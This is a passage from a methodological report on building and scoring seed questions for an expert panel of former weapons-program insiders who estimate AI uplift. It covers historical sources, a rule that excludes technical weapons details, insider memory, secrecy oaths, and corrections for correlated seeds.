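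The evidence on the Soviet biological program is weaker, even though the best history of it, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), is very thorough. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* says the program lasted 65 years and employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, says the book draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. A National Defense University paper by one of the book's authors explains that interviewees learned some facts about the program secondhand, from military scientists who talked about them at work or while relaxing.

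Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, calls the book the most comprehensive single account yet written, but says it is neither comprehensive nor definitive. He blames the gaps mostly on continuing Russian secrecy. The authors found code names for several programs but could learn nothing else about them, and the book doesn't cover the work that the Ministry of Agriculture organized. A staff total for the whole Soviet effort may therefore leave people out.

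Interviews also cause a problem when the panelists are former program scientists. If the "known" answer to a seed question came from an interview with one of the panelists, the question tests that panelist against their own memory and the others against a colleague's.

The Iraq Survey Group's work also includes recollections. One former official told the group that Saddam met nuclear scientists more often in 2001 and 2002, but the official didn't know the details of the projects he mentioned, so an analyst can't turn his account into a seed question. A recollection becomes usable when a dated document supports it, and the document then supplies the true value.

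### Admissible quantities and the hazard rule

The table lists the kinds of quantity a seed set can use, with an example of each. Every example needs a precise definition to have only one answer.

| Quantity | Example | How the figure arose | What the question must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from decision to milestone | 5 years, South Africa, 1974 to 1979 | Documents and interviews (IAEA) | Whether the clock starts in 1971 or 1974 |
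| Peak staff | 125,310, Manhattan Project contractors | The project's personnel report (Wellerstein) | Peak employment or total hires |
| Spending | $2.19 billion, Manhattan Project | Monthly expenditures, copied by a reader of Wellerstein | End date, and whether to adjust for inflation |
| Number of sites | 12 places on the list of South African facilities visited | The inspectors' own list (IAEA) | Whether to count one unbuilt site and one with no apparent link to the program |
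| Share of declared items verified | 817 of 819 missiles imported by Iraq | Supplier data, Iraqi documents and remains (United Nations) | Whether "verified" includes items known only from documents |
| Inspection effort | 22 missions to South Africa, November 1991 to September 1993 | The inspectors' own count (IAEA) | Missions or visits to single facilities, of which there were more than 150 |

A seed set should contain nothing about agents, doses, materials, designs or production methods, even where a government has released the facts. The analyst has to share the answer key with colleagues, reviewers and eventually the panel. A key to technical questions would gather and confirm information that is otherwise scattered among sources of uneven quality.

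Even if the answer key were withheld, the experts' answers to technical questions would be hazardous. If a dozen former weapons scientists gave percentiles for a technical quantity, their pooled distribution would be an expert estimate of it. Leaked answers to a question about staff numbers would do no harm.

Inspectors already work under a similar restriction. Kelley notes that IAEA employees have no formal security clearance, and that the agency's statute forbids spreading weapon designs. When the United States and Russia considered letting the IAEA verify reductions in their nuclear material, one obstacle was that inspectors from as many as 180 countries might learn design details. In Libya, only two cleared inspectors from nuclear-armed states viewed the weapon documents. In South Africa, the IAEA team recommended destroying the remaining photographs and drawings that could reveal a design.

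The restriction also makes the panel easier to run. Former officials often remain bound by secrecy oaths, and those who must avoid a subject can't give honest percentiles about it. Reviewers without a clearance can check a founding date or a budget. But these seed questions are a poor test of technical judgment.

Applying the rule takes some care because admissible and inadmissible facts are often on the same page. The UN's tables of missiles and launchers, for example, are close to passages on what some warheads contained. The analyst can copy only the count and its definition for the panel.

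### Which programs the records leave out

Open records are not a random sample of weapons programs. Kelley counts only three major cases in which international inspectors systematically verified nuclear disarmament: South Africa, Iraq and Libya. South Africa gave up its weapons voluntarily, Iraq lost a war, and Libya abandoned a program that was already failing. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a book on the IAEA's verification work, adds North Korea as a different kind of challenge. Several other states ended nuclear weapons research before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no comparable inspection followed.

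The biological record is similarly skewed. The United States renounced its program and then released parts of its history. The Soviet program became known largely because the country collapsed and its scientists talked. A program that succeeded and stayed secret would supply no calibration questions. The Manhattan Project is an exception because it succeeded and has a rich public record, but it was a wartime effort with a budget that few states could match.

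This matters for scores because seeds from failed programs and seeds from successful ones can produce errors in opposite directions. An expert who spent a career in a well-run program may expect milestones to arrive quickly. If most seeds about duration come from troubled programs, the true values will repeatedly exceed that expert's medians, and the calibration score will fall. The same expert might do well on seeds from well-run programs. The score would then depend partly on which governments opened their archives.

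The records available from each program are also a selective sample. South Africa agreed to broad access but, as Kelley explains, excluded questions about foreign suppliers and military delivery systems, partly because the answers could have led to prosecutions. It also destroyed classified documents just before the announcement. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had withheld some categories of documents from the cache it provided in 1995. Founding dates and budgets probably survive such filtering better than embarrassing facts, such as delays that officials hid from their superiors.

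An analyst can't correct for programs that nobody knows about, but can list each seed's program, how it ended and why the record became public, and then look for imbalances. If eight of ten duration seeds come from failed programs, the analyst can replace some with seeds from the Manhattan Project or the early years of South Africa's program. Adding more seeds from the same few programs would not help much, since errors on them tend to be correlated.

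### What one wrong answer costs

Published estimates of how many people worked in Iraq's nuclear program vary widely. Davis and Kay estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, or 27,000 people in all. NTI puts the combined staff of Iraq's atomic energy commission and its secret weapons organization at about 7,000 when the program peaked in the late 1980s.

The two figures may describe different groups. The 20,000 workers may have belonged to other organizations, or someone may have mistaken a count of scientists for a count of all staff. The Middle East Policy Council also gives 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, but it takes those figures from Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

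Expert A gave percentiles of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 for this question. If the analyst uses 27,000 as the true value, it falls in A's second bin, and A's counts over ten seeds are 1, 4, 4 and 1. If the right answer is instead 7,000, the same percentiles put it in the lowest bin, and the counts become 2, 3, 4 and 1. The four terms of the relative information then sum to 0.178, the test statistic rises from 0.89 to 3.56, and the calibration score falls from 0.83 to 0.31.

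Another panelist, C, gave 5,000, 9,000 and 25,000 on this question and did exactly as well as A on the other nine. C scores 0.31 if the true value is 27,000 and 0.83 if it is 7,000, the reverse of A's scores. Suppose A and C are equally informative and are the only experts with any weight. A puts the chance that AI would shorten the program by more than 30 percent at 5 percent, and C puts it at 40 percent. The agency's pooled estimate then depends on a disputed headcount from the 1980s: it is about 15 percent if Iraq employed 27,000 people and about 30 percent if it employed 7,000.

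A and C stay above the usual threshold of 0.05 whichever figure is right, but a single error in the recorded answers could put some experts below it. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 scores 0.10. If an error moves one of that expert's answers from the second bin to the lowest, the score drops to 0.014, and a cut-off of 0.05 would remove the expert from the pool. Even A would fall to 0.047 after a second error of the same kind.

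A dispute over the true value doesn't affect an expert's calibration score when both candidate values fall in the same bin. Choosing 816 missiles over 817 will almost never change a score, because few experts would place a percentile between 99.6 and 99.8 percent. But almost anyone who gives a sensible range will score differently depending on whether the answer is 7,000 or 27,000 people.

The simplest remedy is to drop the seed. A and C then have identical counts of 1, 3, 4 and 1 over nine seeds, both score 0.73, and the pooled chance is 22.5 percent. Dropping seeds makes the test smaller, however, so a panel with only ten can drop few. The analyst should decide before seeing the experts' answers, because afterward it would be easy to drop whichever seeds hurt a favored panelist.

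The other remedy is to keep the seed and rescore the whole panel under each candidate value. If the pooled distribution for AI uplift barely changes, the seed can stay. If it changes as much as in this example, the analyst can report both results or drop the seed, following a rule set in advance. Three disputed seeds with two candidate values each produce eight versions, which a computer can score almost instantly.

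Both remedies work only if the analyst knows that a dispute exists. A wrong figure will look settled if every source copied it from the same testimony or official history, so the best protection is to trace each true value back to the document where it first appeared.

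## How to write and test seed questions for people who worked in the programs

A seed question with a well-documented answer is still a bad seed if a panelist already knows that answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, say that the experts must not know a seed's answer at the time of the session. This is hard to ensure with former weapons scientists, because the agency chose them for having worked in the programs, and the closer a question is to someone's work, the more likely that person is to remember the answer.

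### What memory does to the scores

For the seed question about how many months passed between a program's authorization and the opening of its main site, a manager who handled both events may remember that the answer is 54. A range of 53 to 55 then shows only how much the manager trusts that memory. An engineer who moved to the site the week it opened knows the opening date but has to estimate the authorization date. A scientist from another country's program knows neither date and has to reason from how long such sites usually take to open.

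The target question is about a program that hasn't happened, so all three have to answer it as the scientist does, with no memory of the outcome. Hanea and Nane warn against seeds that only test memory, and want questions that make experts combine several uncertainties, as the target questions do. The engineer's partial memory is less of a problem, because expertise in a program's history consists largely of partial memories, and the engineer still has to judge how much uncertainty they leave.

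Experts who remember the true values can score higher on both calibration and information. Expert B, from the earlier example, had a calibration score of 0.0018 because six of ten true values fell outside B's ranges. Suppose B had worked in the program behind four of those six seeds, two with true values below B's ranges and two with true values above, and remembered the figures well enough to give ranges two months wide instead of twelve. If two of the four true values then fall just below B's medians and two just above, B's counts become the best possible for ten seeds. A two-month range also has an information score of about 3.4, compared with 1.8 for B's usual ranges. The table shows the result if A and B are the only panelists, and A puts the chance that AI would shorten the program by more than 30 percent at 5 percent while B puts it at 60 percent.

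| What B remembers | B's counts | Calibration | Average information | B's share of the weight | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | under 1% | 5% |
| Four answers, closely | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 80% | 49% |
| Four answers, exactly | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 66% | 41% |
| Nine answers, exactly | 1, 9, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 3.2 | 2% | 6% |

B's views on AI are the same in every row. Exact recall helps B less than close recall, for the same reason that four exact medians lowered A's score in the earlier example. The last set of counts comes from *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to show that near-perfect medians can produce a terrible calibration score. An analyst can't rely on this effect to catch people with good memories, because it lowers the scores of only those who remember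 almost every figure exactly.

Memory can also lower an expert's score. A former official may firmly remember a staff of 7,000 from a document that counted only scientists, and so give a narrow range that misses the true total. The official then scores low for trusting a memory too much, which may have little to do with how they would judge something new.

### How an aircraft panel lost eleven experts

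*Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes a panel that the Australian Department of Defence ran in 2017. The department wanted to know how many aircraft it might lose over the life of a fleet, but it had never flown that type. It emailed its experts a spreadsheet with 17 target questions and 15 seed questions, mostly mixed together, and gave them two and a half weeks. They could read what they liked and talk to anyone outside the panel, but were not to look up the references for the seed questions.

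The spreadsheet contained links to those references. Some experts misread the instructions and took the links for background reading. Others never opened them but found the answers in publications that quoted the same sources. Hemming and colleagues removed 11 of the 20 experts from the scoring because each had looked up or already known at least one answer. With only nine left, they had to merge two workshops they had treated as separate groups.

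A typical expert among those nine gave 90 percent ranges that contained just 5 of the 14 true values. In a group that overconfident, someone who had looked up half the answers would probably have received most of the weight. Leaving out the 11 made little difference to the equally weighted answers on the target questions, so the main loss was to the test. These staff were estimating losses of an aircraft that their own forces had never operated, whereas former weapons scientists may remember the answers from their own work and could spoil their seed questions without looking anything up.

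### Questions that insiders can't answer from memory

The simplest protection is to ask people only about programs in which they had no part. A former manager from South Africa's program could answer seed questions about Iraq and the United States. The rule has to cover inspectors too, but it would exclude almost every question from the inspection record for someone with a career like Kelley's, in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. It also doesn't stop people from having read the answers, since retired officials read histories of other programs and some of them write such histories.

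People are less likely to remember a quantity that the analyst has derived from several records. Many readers know that the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, but few could say what share of its spending through 1946 had occurred by the end of August 1945 (80 percent, according to the monthly figures). Derived percentages can also match the form of the target question, which asks for a percentage saving in time. For example, the analyst could ask what percentage less time a program's second site took to open than its first, with negative answers allowed. Hanea and Nane want seed questions in exactly the same format as the targets, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another.

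An error in any of the underlying records makes a derived quantity wrong. Ratios also confuse people. In the aircraft study, some experts couldn't tell which quantities to compare, and Hemming and colleagues had to switch to plain numbers for the second round. They noticed only then that they had asked for the same thing in two of the seed questions.

Another option is to use unpublished figures from official files. Hanea and Nane say that analysts typically use official reports that are not yet public, such as confidential reports on Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (Research Outreach, 2021), an article that Cooke and his colleagues approved, also says that seeds often come from such reports. A weapons panel could use a declassified budget table that no historian has quoted. Somebody would have to find the table, though, and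 nobody would have had a chance to dispute its unpublished figures.

The analyst can also use a document that is due for release soon after the session. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate vaccination rates for 2015 to 2018, when the only source is a World Health Organization report due in December. They count this as a prediction in the experts' own field, the kind of seed they consider most desirable. They would use questions about the past in a neighboring field only as a last resort.

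For former insiders, however, a release date offers less protection than this ranking implies. If an archive plans to open a program's budget file next spring, most of the panel will have to predict the total, but the official who drew up the budget may remember it. Only a quantity that doesn't exist yet, such as the number of inspections an international agency will report for the current year, rules out memory for everyone.

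Answers to seed questions may not arrive in time for the analysis. One seed in the aircraft study concerned future rainfall at a weather station, and the figure still wasn't available when the analysis began. Hemming and colleagues substituted an average from nearby stations after checking the idea with two of the experts. There is no such substitute for a budget figure that a censor has blacked out. In their separate study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about future events that would be answered within three to six months, even though the reef is closely monitored. An agency that relies on unreleased documents should prepare a few spare questions.

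### When panelists have to skip different seeds

If experts skip the questions about their own programs, they take different tests. Suppose the panel has twenty seeds and one inspector must skip ten. The inspector's test is more lenient because it is shorter, and the remaining seeds may be easier or harder than the skipped ones.

To make the scores comparable, the analyst can calculate each expert's score as if they had answered only ten seeds. EXCALIBUR, the standard software for the classical model, has a setting for this called calibration power. According to *Glossary EXCALIBUR*, the software multiplies the test statistic by the chosen power, which can be from 0.1 to 1. At 0.5, the test distinguishes between experts only as well as one with half as many seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend lowering the power only to compare studies of different sizes, but the reasoning also applies to panelists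 who answered different numbers of seeds.

The adjustment weakens the test for everyone. Suppose a colleague answered all twenty seeds with ranges that missed eight true values, four on each side, and the other true values were split evenly around the medians. The colleague's calibration score is 0.006 at full power and 0.10 at half power, so the colleague passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only because the inspector had to skip questions. A better expert, who missed four values instead of eight, scores 0.62 at full power and 0.83 at half power. The better expert's score is about 100 times the colleague's at full power but only about 8 times at half power.

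Missing answers cause even more trouble in cross-validation, where the analyst repeatedly sets weights on some of the seeds and tests the pooled distribution on the rest. In some splits, the inspector may have answered hardly any of the seeds used to set the weights. Code that requires a complete table of answers may have to drop the inspector, and the analyst would then be testing a panel without one of its most experienced members.

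The best solution is a common set of seed questions about programs in which no panelist took part. If one widely traveled inspector makes that impossible, the agency may do better to leave that person out of the scoring and invite them to contribute arguments instead. The analyst should base exclusions on service records and settle them before the session, because experts could otherwise avoid hard questions by claiming to remember the answers. It is still worth asking them afterward which figures they had seen before and recalculating the weights without those answers to see how much changes.

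### From a rough draft to a usable question

Cooke and his coauthors consider it impossible to give an effective procedure for producing meaningful seeds, as Hemming and colleagues report. Ambiguity, at least, is easier to prevent. The IAEA's 1993 report on South Africa counts 22 inspection missions, and an analyst might start with this draft:

> How many inspections did it take to verify South Africa's disarmament?

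A knowledgeable person could reasonably answer 20 or 200, depending on whether they count missions or visits to single facilities, so the analyst has to choose a unit. The draft also lacks an end date and doesn't specify whose count decides the answer. Experts need some background as well. The missions began in November 1991, but South Africa didn't disclose its weapons program until March 1993. Someone who assumed that inspections started with the disclosure would be estimating six months of work instead of nearly two years. A better version would be:

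> According to the IAEA's 1993 report on South Africa, how many missions did the agency send to the country from November 1991 to September 1993? Count each trip by a team as one mission, however many facilities it visited. The missions began before South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons program in March 1993 and continued afterward. Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of missions.

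Before using this question, the analyst should confirm that its definition of a mission matches the agency's own. Because the question names the report, the report's figure counts as the correct answer even if a historian later finds another mission. Naming the report also tells the experts where to look, so they must answer in a setting where they can't look anything up.

The question still has a weakness because its answer, 22, is a small whole number. Several experts could easily pick it as a percentile, and exact matches distort the calibration score. The number of facility visits would produce fewer matches, but the IAEA gives it only as "more than 150", which is too imprecise to serve as the true value.

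Smaller numbers cause worse problems. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one. The only whole number below one is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of reefs. A question about the number of main sites in a small weapons program would raise the same problem.

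The analyst should also avoid questions whose true value is the lowest or highest possible answer. In the aircraft study, one true value was the highest possible answer. Hemming and colleagues had moved the experts' answers slightly away from such limits to let the software process them, so nobody's range could contain the true value. Two of the thirteen questions in the reef study had a true value of zero. When Hemming and colleagues replaced those zeros with a tiny positive number, the median calibration score of the equally weighted groups rose from 0.36 to more than 0.53. For an analyst with Iraq's missile records, the 16 percent that inspectors verified physically is therefore a safer seed than the 99.8 percent they accounted for on paper.

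A dry run can catch many of these faults. Hanea and Nane suggest that one or two specialists read all the documents, comment on every question and estimate how long the session will take. Hemming and colleagues want at least two people who know the field to check that the seeds are a fair test. Anyone who helps with the seeds can't serve on the panel, which leaves fewer weapons specialists to choose from when there are already so few. Historians who know the archives could do some of this work, as could the inspector whose career already rules out most of the seeds.

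A dry run should include the target questions. In the aircraft panel, the experts discovered during the workshop that one target question had two equally valid interpretations, and the organizers had to split it in two.

### Running the session

*How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson 2016) lists training the experts as the last step before the session. Retired officials may never have stated a percentile. Hanea and Nane mention experts who give the same number for two percentiles, or who answer 0 or 100 percent when a quantity is only close to that limit. They advise using an example to explain why equal percentiles are a problem. Some analysts have the experts practice on questions about the weather, so that they concentrate on expressing uncertainty. For a weapons panel, this also avoids using up scarce historical facts.

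The agency has to decide whether to ask for percentiles directly. The aircraft panel used the same four-step format as SaferAI's panels, in which experts state their confidence in a range instead of giving fixed percentiles. Hemming and colleagues then stretched or shrank each range to represent 90 percent confidence. Suppose an expert gives a range of 5 to 30 percent for AI uplift, with a best guess of 12 percent and 60 percent confidence. The distance from the best guess to each end of the range grows by half, so the new range is 1.5 to 39 percent. This rescaling changed some of the aircraft experts' answers so much that they became uninformative.

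The four-step format seems to reduce overconfidence, and people who dislike statistical language find it comfortable. Hemming and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since asking for percentiles directly requires fewer assumptions about what the experts meant. The agency should use the same format for seeds and targets. If it uses the four steps, it should let the experts review and correct their converted ranges.

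When a panel works remotely and the seeds concern the past, Hanea and Nane want each expert to answer the seeds with a facilitator present, for instance on a video call. The experts can answer the target questions later. For a weapons panel, a supervised room without phones, web access or AI tools would be safer, because a facilitator on a video call can't see a second screen. Public histories are easy to search, and an AI model with web access could probably find the number of IAEA missions in seconds.

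If the experts later research the target questions with all their usual tools, the seed questions, which they answered without help, will have tested a different kind of judgment. The agency could reduce this mismatch by collecting first answers to the target questions in the same room, before the experts do any further reading.

The panel should not discuss the seeds before scoring. The aircraft panel did, following the IDEA protocol, and eight of its nine scored experts became better calibrated afterward. The organizers asked those who had seen an answer to keep quiet while the others discussed it. But on a panel of former insiders, one person who remembers an answer could quickly give it to everyone else. It would be safer to score private answers to the seeds and save the discussion for AI uplift, although the scores would then describe each expert's judgment before colleagues have challenged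 it.

### Classified seeds and secrecy oaths

Classified files could supply seeds that no panelist can search for, but only people with the right clearance could write, answer or score them. The need for clearance caused trouble even for the aircraft panel, whose seeds came from public websites and journals. University researchers who knew the classical model could give the department only general advice until their clearances arrived. By the time they could review the seeds, the department had already sent them out.

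The researchers found that the seeds and the targets had different formats. Ten seeds were also too few for the cross-validation they had planned, so the department sent the experts five more. An agency that wants outside help should therefore get security clearances for its analysts before anyone writes a question. It will also need a secure room and computers that can legally store the answers.

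Classified seeds would also exclude the many inspectors who lack a clearance. An international panel would have the same problem, because one government's clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see another's files. The agency could run separate panels, but then it couldn't compare all the experts on the same seeds.

Secrecy oaths restrict what experts can say even when every seed question comes from a public source. A former official may have to avoid a subject that newspapers have covered for years. They might give a deliberately vague range, which would lower their information score, or refuse to answer, which could suggest that there is something to hide. An unusually narrow range can also reveal information if the government has never acknowledged the program.

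For these reasons the analyst should use only programs that governments have officially acknowledged, and have the relevant authorities review the questions in advance. Before they see the questions, panelists could privately strike out any program they can't discuss, without giving a reason. The analyst would treat those gaps like gaps due to service in a program.

Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions and stating what kind of seed each one is. If the agency can't publish the questions, it can still publish how many seeds came from each type of record and how many true values fell in each of an expert's four bins. Hemming and colleagues want analysts to print these counts beside the calibration scores in any case. Readers can use them to recalculate every calibration score without seeing the questions. Information scores depend on the percentiles themselves, so a second cleared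 team would have to check those.

The agency can replace the experts' names with letters, but on a panel of twelve this may do little to hide their identities. If the published results show that expert F skipped every question about Libya, F's former colleagues will probably know who F is.

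## How many seeds are needed when they come from few programs

Dropping disputed figures and questions about the panelists' own programs leaves fewer seeds, and most panels start with few. In the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke analyzed, panels answered between 7 and 17 seed questions, and 17 of the 33 panels answered exactly ten. Earlier studies used between 5 and 55. There is no agreed minimum. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen, a critic of the classical model, as suggesting that the model probably needs more than ten seeds, and adds that beyond some number, more seeds may not improve the pooled distribution.

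With so few seeds, one question can greatly change an expert's score. Colson and Cooke report that removing one seed can change a calibration score by a factor of three or more. Expert B's ranges missed six of ten true values, for a score of 0.0018. Dropping one of the six misses raises that score to 0.0085, while dropping one of the four hits lowers it to 0.0007. B's score is low in either case, but an expert close to the cut-off could gain or lose all their weight because of one question.

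Colson and Cooke also computed weights from subsets of each panel's seeds. The weights varied much less as the subsets grew to about 70 percent of the seeds, and only a little less after that. In cross-validation, the number of seeds was almost uncorrelated with how well performance weights did, though few of these panels had more than 15 seeds.

A weapons panel could not add many seeds, and the gain from adding them might be small. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted seven AI models with a scoring formula different from Cooke's. Going from five seeds per subject to fifty raised the accuracy of the pooled answers on a multiple-choice test from 85.9 to 87.4 percent. They had thousands of exam questions to draw on, but an analyst who wanted fifty seeds about weapons would have to take most of them from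 the same few programs.

### One surprise counted many times

Suppose a program was much larger than outsiders would guess, and so were its staff, its spending, its number of sites and the number of visits inspectors later needed. An expert who doesn't know the program's size will set the median too low on all four questions, as will most of the other panelists. Each of them has misjudged one fact, but the calibration score treats it as four separate errors.

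An expert's score can fall sharply this way even if the expert isn't overconfident. Suppose six of ten seeds come from this program, and all six true values fall between the expert's median and 95th percentile. The other four are split evenly around the medians. The counts in the four ranges are 0, 2, 8 and 0, and the score is 0.11. If the analyst doubles the number of seeds and the new ones follow the same pattern, the counts become 0, 4, 16 and 0, and the score drops to 0.008. It drops even though the expert's ranges contained all twenty true values and the extra questions about the large program added nothing to what the first six had shown.

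Calleo's October 2026 preprint calculates how much such repetition distorts the score. The chi-square test behind the score assumes that the seeds are independent, and Calleo notes that analysts rarely state or check this assumption. If the seeds are positively related, the test statistic has a larger variance than the chi-square distribution, so too many well-calibrated experts get low scores. Few people have had time to check the preprint, but the basic idea is well established. Survey statisticians have corrected similar tests for related observations since the 1980s.

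This problem affects even the ideal expert Calleo considers, whose probabilities for each seed are exactly right given what the expert knows. The true values can still deviate together from the expert's estimates, because they share a cause the expert doesn't know. Someone who knows part of that cause is less affected. The scoring is therefore hardest on well-calibrated people who know little about the programs in the seed set. This is awkward for a weapons panel, where everyone answers as an outsider because people are supposed to skip their own programs.

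### From correlation to effective seeds

Calleo measures how closely two seeds are related by comparing where their true values fall within the expert's distributions. If the true value for one seed falls at the 80th percentile, a high percentile on another may be more likely. The preprint converts these percentiles to positions on a bell curve and calls the correlation between two of them ρ, which is zero for unrelated seeds and close to 1 for seeds that nearly repeat each other.

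The design effect measures how much more the fractions in an expert's bins vary than they would with independent seeds. For the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, Calleo's formula can be written as

design effect = 1 + (1/N) × Σ h(ρᵢⱼ)

h(ρ) = 0.271ρ + 0.213ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different seeds, so each pair counts twice. h(ρ) is smaller than ρ because sorting true values into four wide bins weakens the correlation between them. For example, h(0.5) is about 0.21. The effective number of seeds is N divided by the design effect.

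If a panel has n seeds from each program, and seeds have the same correlation ρ within every program and none between programs, the design effect is 1 + (n − 1) × h(ρ). Ten seeds from one program with a correlation of 0.3 have a design effect of about 1.9, so they count as roughly five independent seeds.

Adding seeds from the same source can make up for this only up to a limit. If every pair has a correlation of at least ρ, the design effect is at least 1 + 0.271ρ(N − 1), so the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ, however large N becomes. In Calleo's example, the minimum correlation is 0.25, which allows no more than about 15 effective seeds. If every correlation is exactly 0.25, the full formula gives a stricter limit. Twenty seeds then count as about 8, a hundred count as about 11, and the effective number never exceeds 12.

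Calleo tested the theory on simulated panels of six well-calibrated experts. The seeds were random points on a square, and closer points were more strongly related. With ten independent seeds, 2.9 percent of the experts scored below 0.05. When the seeds were fairly strongly dependent, the share was 10.3 percent with ten seeds, 25.8 percent with thirty and 62.3 percent with a hundred. Using few seeds therefore limits the harm from dependence, because a small set never provides enough apparent evidence to give many good experts low scores.

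The simplest correction is to replace N in the calibration formula with the effective number of seeds. EXCALIBUR's calibration power setting already does this if the analyst sets it to 1 divided by the design effect, but until now nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing a particular value. When there are few seeds, Calleo prefers more refined corrections, such as a bootstrap score. A computer simulates many sets of correlated seeds for a well-calibrated expert, and the score is the share of sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real expert's. When Calleo used the true correlations in the simulation, between 3.4 and 6.0 percent of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05 in every setting.

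Correcting the test for dependence among seeds makes it fairer, but it then detects fewer overconfident experts. With thirty independent seeds, the test detected 65 percent of experts whose ranges were 35 percent narrower than they should have been. Under fairly strong dependence, the corrected test detected about 34 percent of them. The uncorrected test flagged 72 percent, but it also flagged 28 percent of the well-calibrated experts.

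In practice, the analyst has to estimate the correlations from the same answers that determine the scores. If every true value about Iraq lies above an expert's median, the expert may be biased, or the values for Iraq may have been surprisingly high. The analyst can't fully separate these explanations with one set of true values. Calleo therefore estimates dependence only from the order in which the true values fall within an expert's distributions, so that a general bias isn't mistaken for dependence. This worked well when dependence was weak, but when it was strong, between 5.9 and 12.9 percent of good experts still had bootstrap scores below 0.05. The bootstrap score did worse when a shared cause made all the true values more extreme in both directions, which looks exactly like overconfidence.

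### Evidence from published panels

Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, which had between 7 and 21 seeds each. Most of these studies don't record how their seeds are related, so Calleo calculated the scores under various assumed design effects. If the seeds are independent, 75 percent of the experts score below 0.05, compared with 53 percent if the design effect is 2.

Optimized weights change less, because they usually go to one or two experts who remain at the top. But a design effect of 1.25 still moves more than 5 percent of the total weight in 29 percent of the studies, and in one study it moves a third. With a design effect of 2, more than 5 percent of the weight moves in 44 percent of the studies. The set of experts who receive any weight then changes in one study out of five, and the expert with the most weight changes in about one out of eleven.

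For three studies, Calleo could estimate the dependence because the seeds had clear attributes. One of these studies, on political violence, is close to what a weapons panel would look like. Its 21 seeds were questions about terrorist attacks, insurgencies and deadly conflicts in eight regions over five periods. Eight of them were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, one for each region, so an unexpected worldwide surge would have affected the answers to all eight. The estimated design effect was about 1.9, so the 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones.

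All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and one of them received 98 percent of the weight. The bootstrap correction raised that expert's score to 0.047 and cut the weight to 85 percent, but every other expert still scored below 0.01. The panel therefore did perform poorly, although related seeds had made its performance look worse than it was.

The estimate of 11 depends partly on a limit the analyst sets. In Calleo's model, the correlation between two seeds fades as they differ in more attributes (region, period and kind of quantity), and the analyst limits how slowly it can fade. In all three studies, the estimated rate of fading was at that limit. With a tighter limit, the 21 seeds count as about 14 and the leading expert's score is 0.018, while with a looser one they count as about 8 and the score is 0.10. The usual threshold lies between these two scores.

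The other two studies gave similar results. In a second panel on terrorism and conflict, 18 seeds counted as about 13. One expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but fell back below 0.05 with a tighter cap. In a panel on oil and economic growth, 20 seeds counted as about 11, and the best expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107. That expert stayed above 0.05 under every specification Calleo tried. The corrected scores are therefore a better guide to a whole panel than to an individual expert near the threshold.

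### What happens to experts A and B

Suppose A and B answered ten seeds about two programs, five on each. If the correlation within each program is about 0.56, the design effect is 2 and the ten seeds count as five. B's test statistic falls from 15.0 to 7.5, and B's calibration score rises from 0.0018 to 0.057. The table shows other effective numbers of seeds, using the simple correction and the same information scores as before, 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B. The last column is the pooled chance that AI would shorten the program by more than 30 percent, which A puts at 5 percent and B at 60 percent.

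| Effective seeds | A's calibration | B's calibration | B's share of the weight | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.0018 | under 1% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.015 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.057 | 16% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 40% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 54% | 35% |

With five effective seeds, B passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and the agency's estimate more than doubles, even though neither expert has changed an answer.

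The last row shows a serious flaw in the weights. As the evidence runs out, both calibration scores approach 1, so the information scores decide the weights. B eventually gets three quarters of the weight because B's ranges are narrower, even though the only evidence about B suggests that they are too narrow. Ten seeds from a single program would count as about two if their correlation were 0.8. An analyst with so little evidence should use equal weights, which would give a pooled chance of 32.5 percent here.

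Correcting the scores less clearly improves the pooled distribution when there is more evidence. Calleo simulated two panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and tested the resulting distributions on 40 new questions. Four experts were poorly calibrated in one panel, and two were mildly miscalibrated in the other. The error score penalizes percentiles that are far from the true value. Performance weights without an optimized cut-off produced errors 13 to 19 percent lower than equal weights. Optimized weights, which left only one or two experts with much influence, improved on equal weights little or not at all.

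The correction made the results slightly worse. Under the strongest dependence, in the panel with more bad experts, the error was 83 percent of the equal-weight figure with the ordinary scores and 86 percent with the corrected ones. The ordinary scores unfairly put about a quarter of the well-calibrated generalists below 0.05, compared with 9 percent after the correction. But they also penalized the bad experts more, and the panels included well-informed experts who could receive the weight the generalists lost. Calleo concludes that the correction makes the score meaningful as a p-value and as a basis for a cut-off, but doesn't by itself improve forecasts.

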